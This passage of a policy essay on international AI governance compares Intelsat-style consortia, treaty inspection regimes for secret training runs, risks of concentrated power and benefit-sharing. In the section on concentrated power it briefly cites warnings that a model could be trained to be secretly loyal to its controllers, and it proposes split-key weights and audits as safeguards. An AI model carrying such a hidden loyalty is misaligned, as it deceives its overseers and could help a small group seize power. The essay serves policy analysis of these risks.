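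William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, suggested in 2025 that an international AI project could learn from Intelsat, which 11 countries founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Members invested in it and voted according to their shares. The United States started with about 61% of the votes, but important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member had, so it had to win over about a third of the other votes. A permanent agreement later limited any one member to 40% of the votes.

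Intelsat is an encouraging example because the United States gave up some control over a valuable technology in which it was far ahead, and gained partners and customers in return. It is less encouraging about cooperation between rivals, because the Soviet Union stayed out and founded its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971. A second satellite network did no harm, but a second AI project would continue the race. A member of a joint AI project could also copy the model, which Intelsat's members could not do with a satellite.

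### A suspected secret training run

These bodies would respond differently if one member's intelligence agency believed that another member was running 20,000 H100s in an undeclared building. At 40% utilisation, those chips would do about 7 × 10^23 operations a day.

| Body | What it could do next | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate like the IAEA | Ask to enter, and report a refusal to the UN Security Council | Any permanent member can veto a penalty |
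| MIRI's treaty | Demand a reply within five days, then send inspectors and call for sanctions | The United States and China must agree |
| Safety laboratory | Suspend the suspect's access to its computers | It has no right to inspect anyone |
| Exclusive project | Declare a breach of the moratorium and withhold benefits | It needs someone else to inspect and enforce |
| Weighted-vote consortium | Suspend the suspect's votes and access, if its charter forbids separate projects | The suspect may be the largest shareholder |

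In 1993, North Korea refused to let IAEA inspectors into two suspicious sites. The inspectors had found inconsistencies in its declarations about plutonium, and the United States had shown the agency's board satellite pictures of the sites. The board reported North Korea to the Security Council. After years of negotiation and a deal that broke down, North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected the problem, but the other governments could not agree on an effective response.

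MIRI's treaty would be faster. The suspected run would pass 10^24 operations in a day and a half and reach about 3.5 × 10^24 by the five-day deadline. At that rate, the run would need roughly two years to match the largest runs of 2025, so the delay matters only if the danger begins near the treaty's deliberately low limit.

The problem is more serious if the suspect is China or the United States. The Executive Council must approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, and it acts by consensus, so the suspect could apparently block an inspection of its own site. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes to stop it within 12 hours. An AI treaty could copy this rule, but only with a council of more than two members. In MIRI's version, each great power would have to rely on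 its own intelligence and its own threats against the other, which is close to the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe.

In a joint project, scientists from rival countries working in the same building would soon notice a secret training run there, and they would know enough about frontier AI to judge how dangerous it might be. They would not learn about runs elsewhere, so an exclusive project would also need an inspectorate. A safety laboratory could help train the inspectors.

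### The danger of concentrated power

Any body strong enough to stop a secret training run might also be dangerous, especially an exclusive project. Its directors, or the government whose soldiers guard the building, might use the world's most capable AI against everyone else. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned that leaders with sole access to such systems could seize power, and that somebody could train a model to be secretly loyal to them.

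Some critics think that even national bodies, which would be weaker, are too powerful. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, rejects a single licensing authority as "too deep a concentration of power" in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. But he also thinks that leaving companies entirely alone is unlikely to work. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that state control of frontier AI could entrench whoever runs the state, and wants safeguards that spread some of the power.

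Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its makers, one to ten people might control it. This is a fair defence of a ban, under which nobody would have superintelligence, but a weaker defence of an exclusive project, which would have superintelligence and no competitor.

One safeguard is to encrypt the weights and divide the key. Suppose seven members each hold a part and any five parts unlock the model. If each member independently had a 10% chance of joining a plot to misuse it, the chance that five or more would join is about 0.02%. Any three members could also block a legitimate use, and if each member independently had a 10% chance of refusing, that would happen about 2.6% of the time. Real members are not independent, and five close allies could act together, so the parts should go to states that distrust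 each other.

A divided key protects the weights only while they are in storage. Someone could give the model a secret loyalty during training, and its operators can misuse it once it is running. Members would also need auditors who can examine the training records and log what the model is asked to do, and a safe way for staff to report abuses. Giving several members a new capability on the same day would also help, because no single government could use it before the rest could respond.

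### Buying consent with shared benefits

Most countries will never host a frontier developer, so by joining a treaty they would mainly give up an option they barely have. But their help in enforcing it matters, since chips can pass through their ports and developers can move to their cities, and they may want something in return. O'Keefe suggests letting each country choose from cheap access to models, help in adapting them, dedicated computing capacity, training for local staff, and cash. He wants the recipients to help design the programme from the start, partly because many of them feel they received less civil help under the nuclear bargain than they were promised.

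A member is more tempted to cheat if it can keep using what the others shared after they expel it. Suppose a country gets AI services worth 10 a year and values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's. Its future services are then worth 90 today. If it receives them over the internet, it loses the full 90 when the others expel it, so it would not gain from a secret project worth 60. If it received chips and model weights that kept providing half the value after expulsion, it would lose only 45 and would gain from the project. O'Keefe therefore warns against giving members assets they could keep after breaking the agreement.

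Remote access has an equally clear drawback for the recipient, who can suddenly lose it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the company saw no way to comply except to switch both off for everyone. The public got Fable 5 back after 18 days. Anthropic said the department's letter had not specified the security concern. A hospital abroad that depended on the model would have had no warning and nobody to appeal to.

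Countries in this position are increasingly interested in an international body. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). To be useful to these countries, a promise of benefits would have to bind suppliers as well as recipients. For example, suppliers could keep the weights but agree to cut off a member only after an independent panel finds a breach, and only with notice for hospitals and other essential services. The United States would have to give up the power it used in June, at least towards members that kept the rules.
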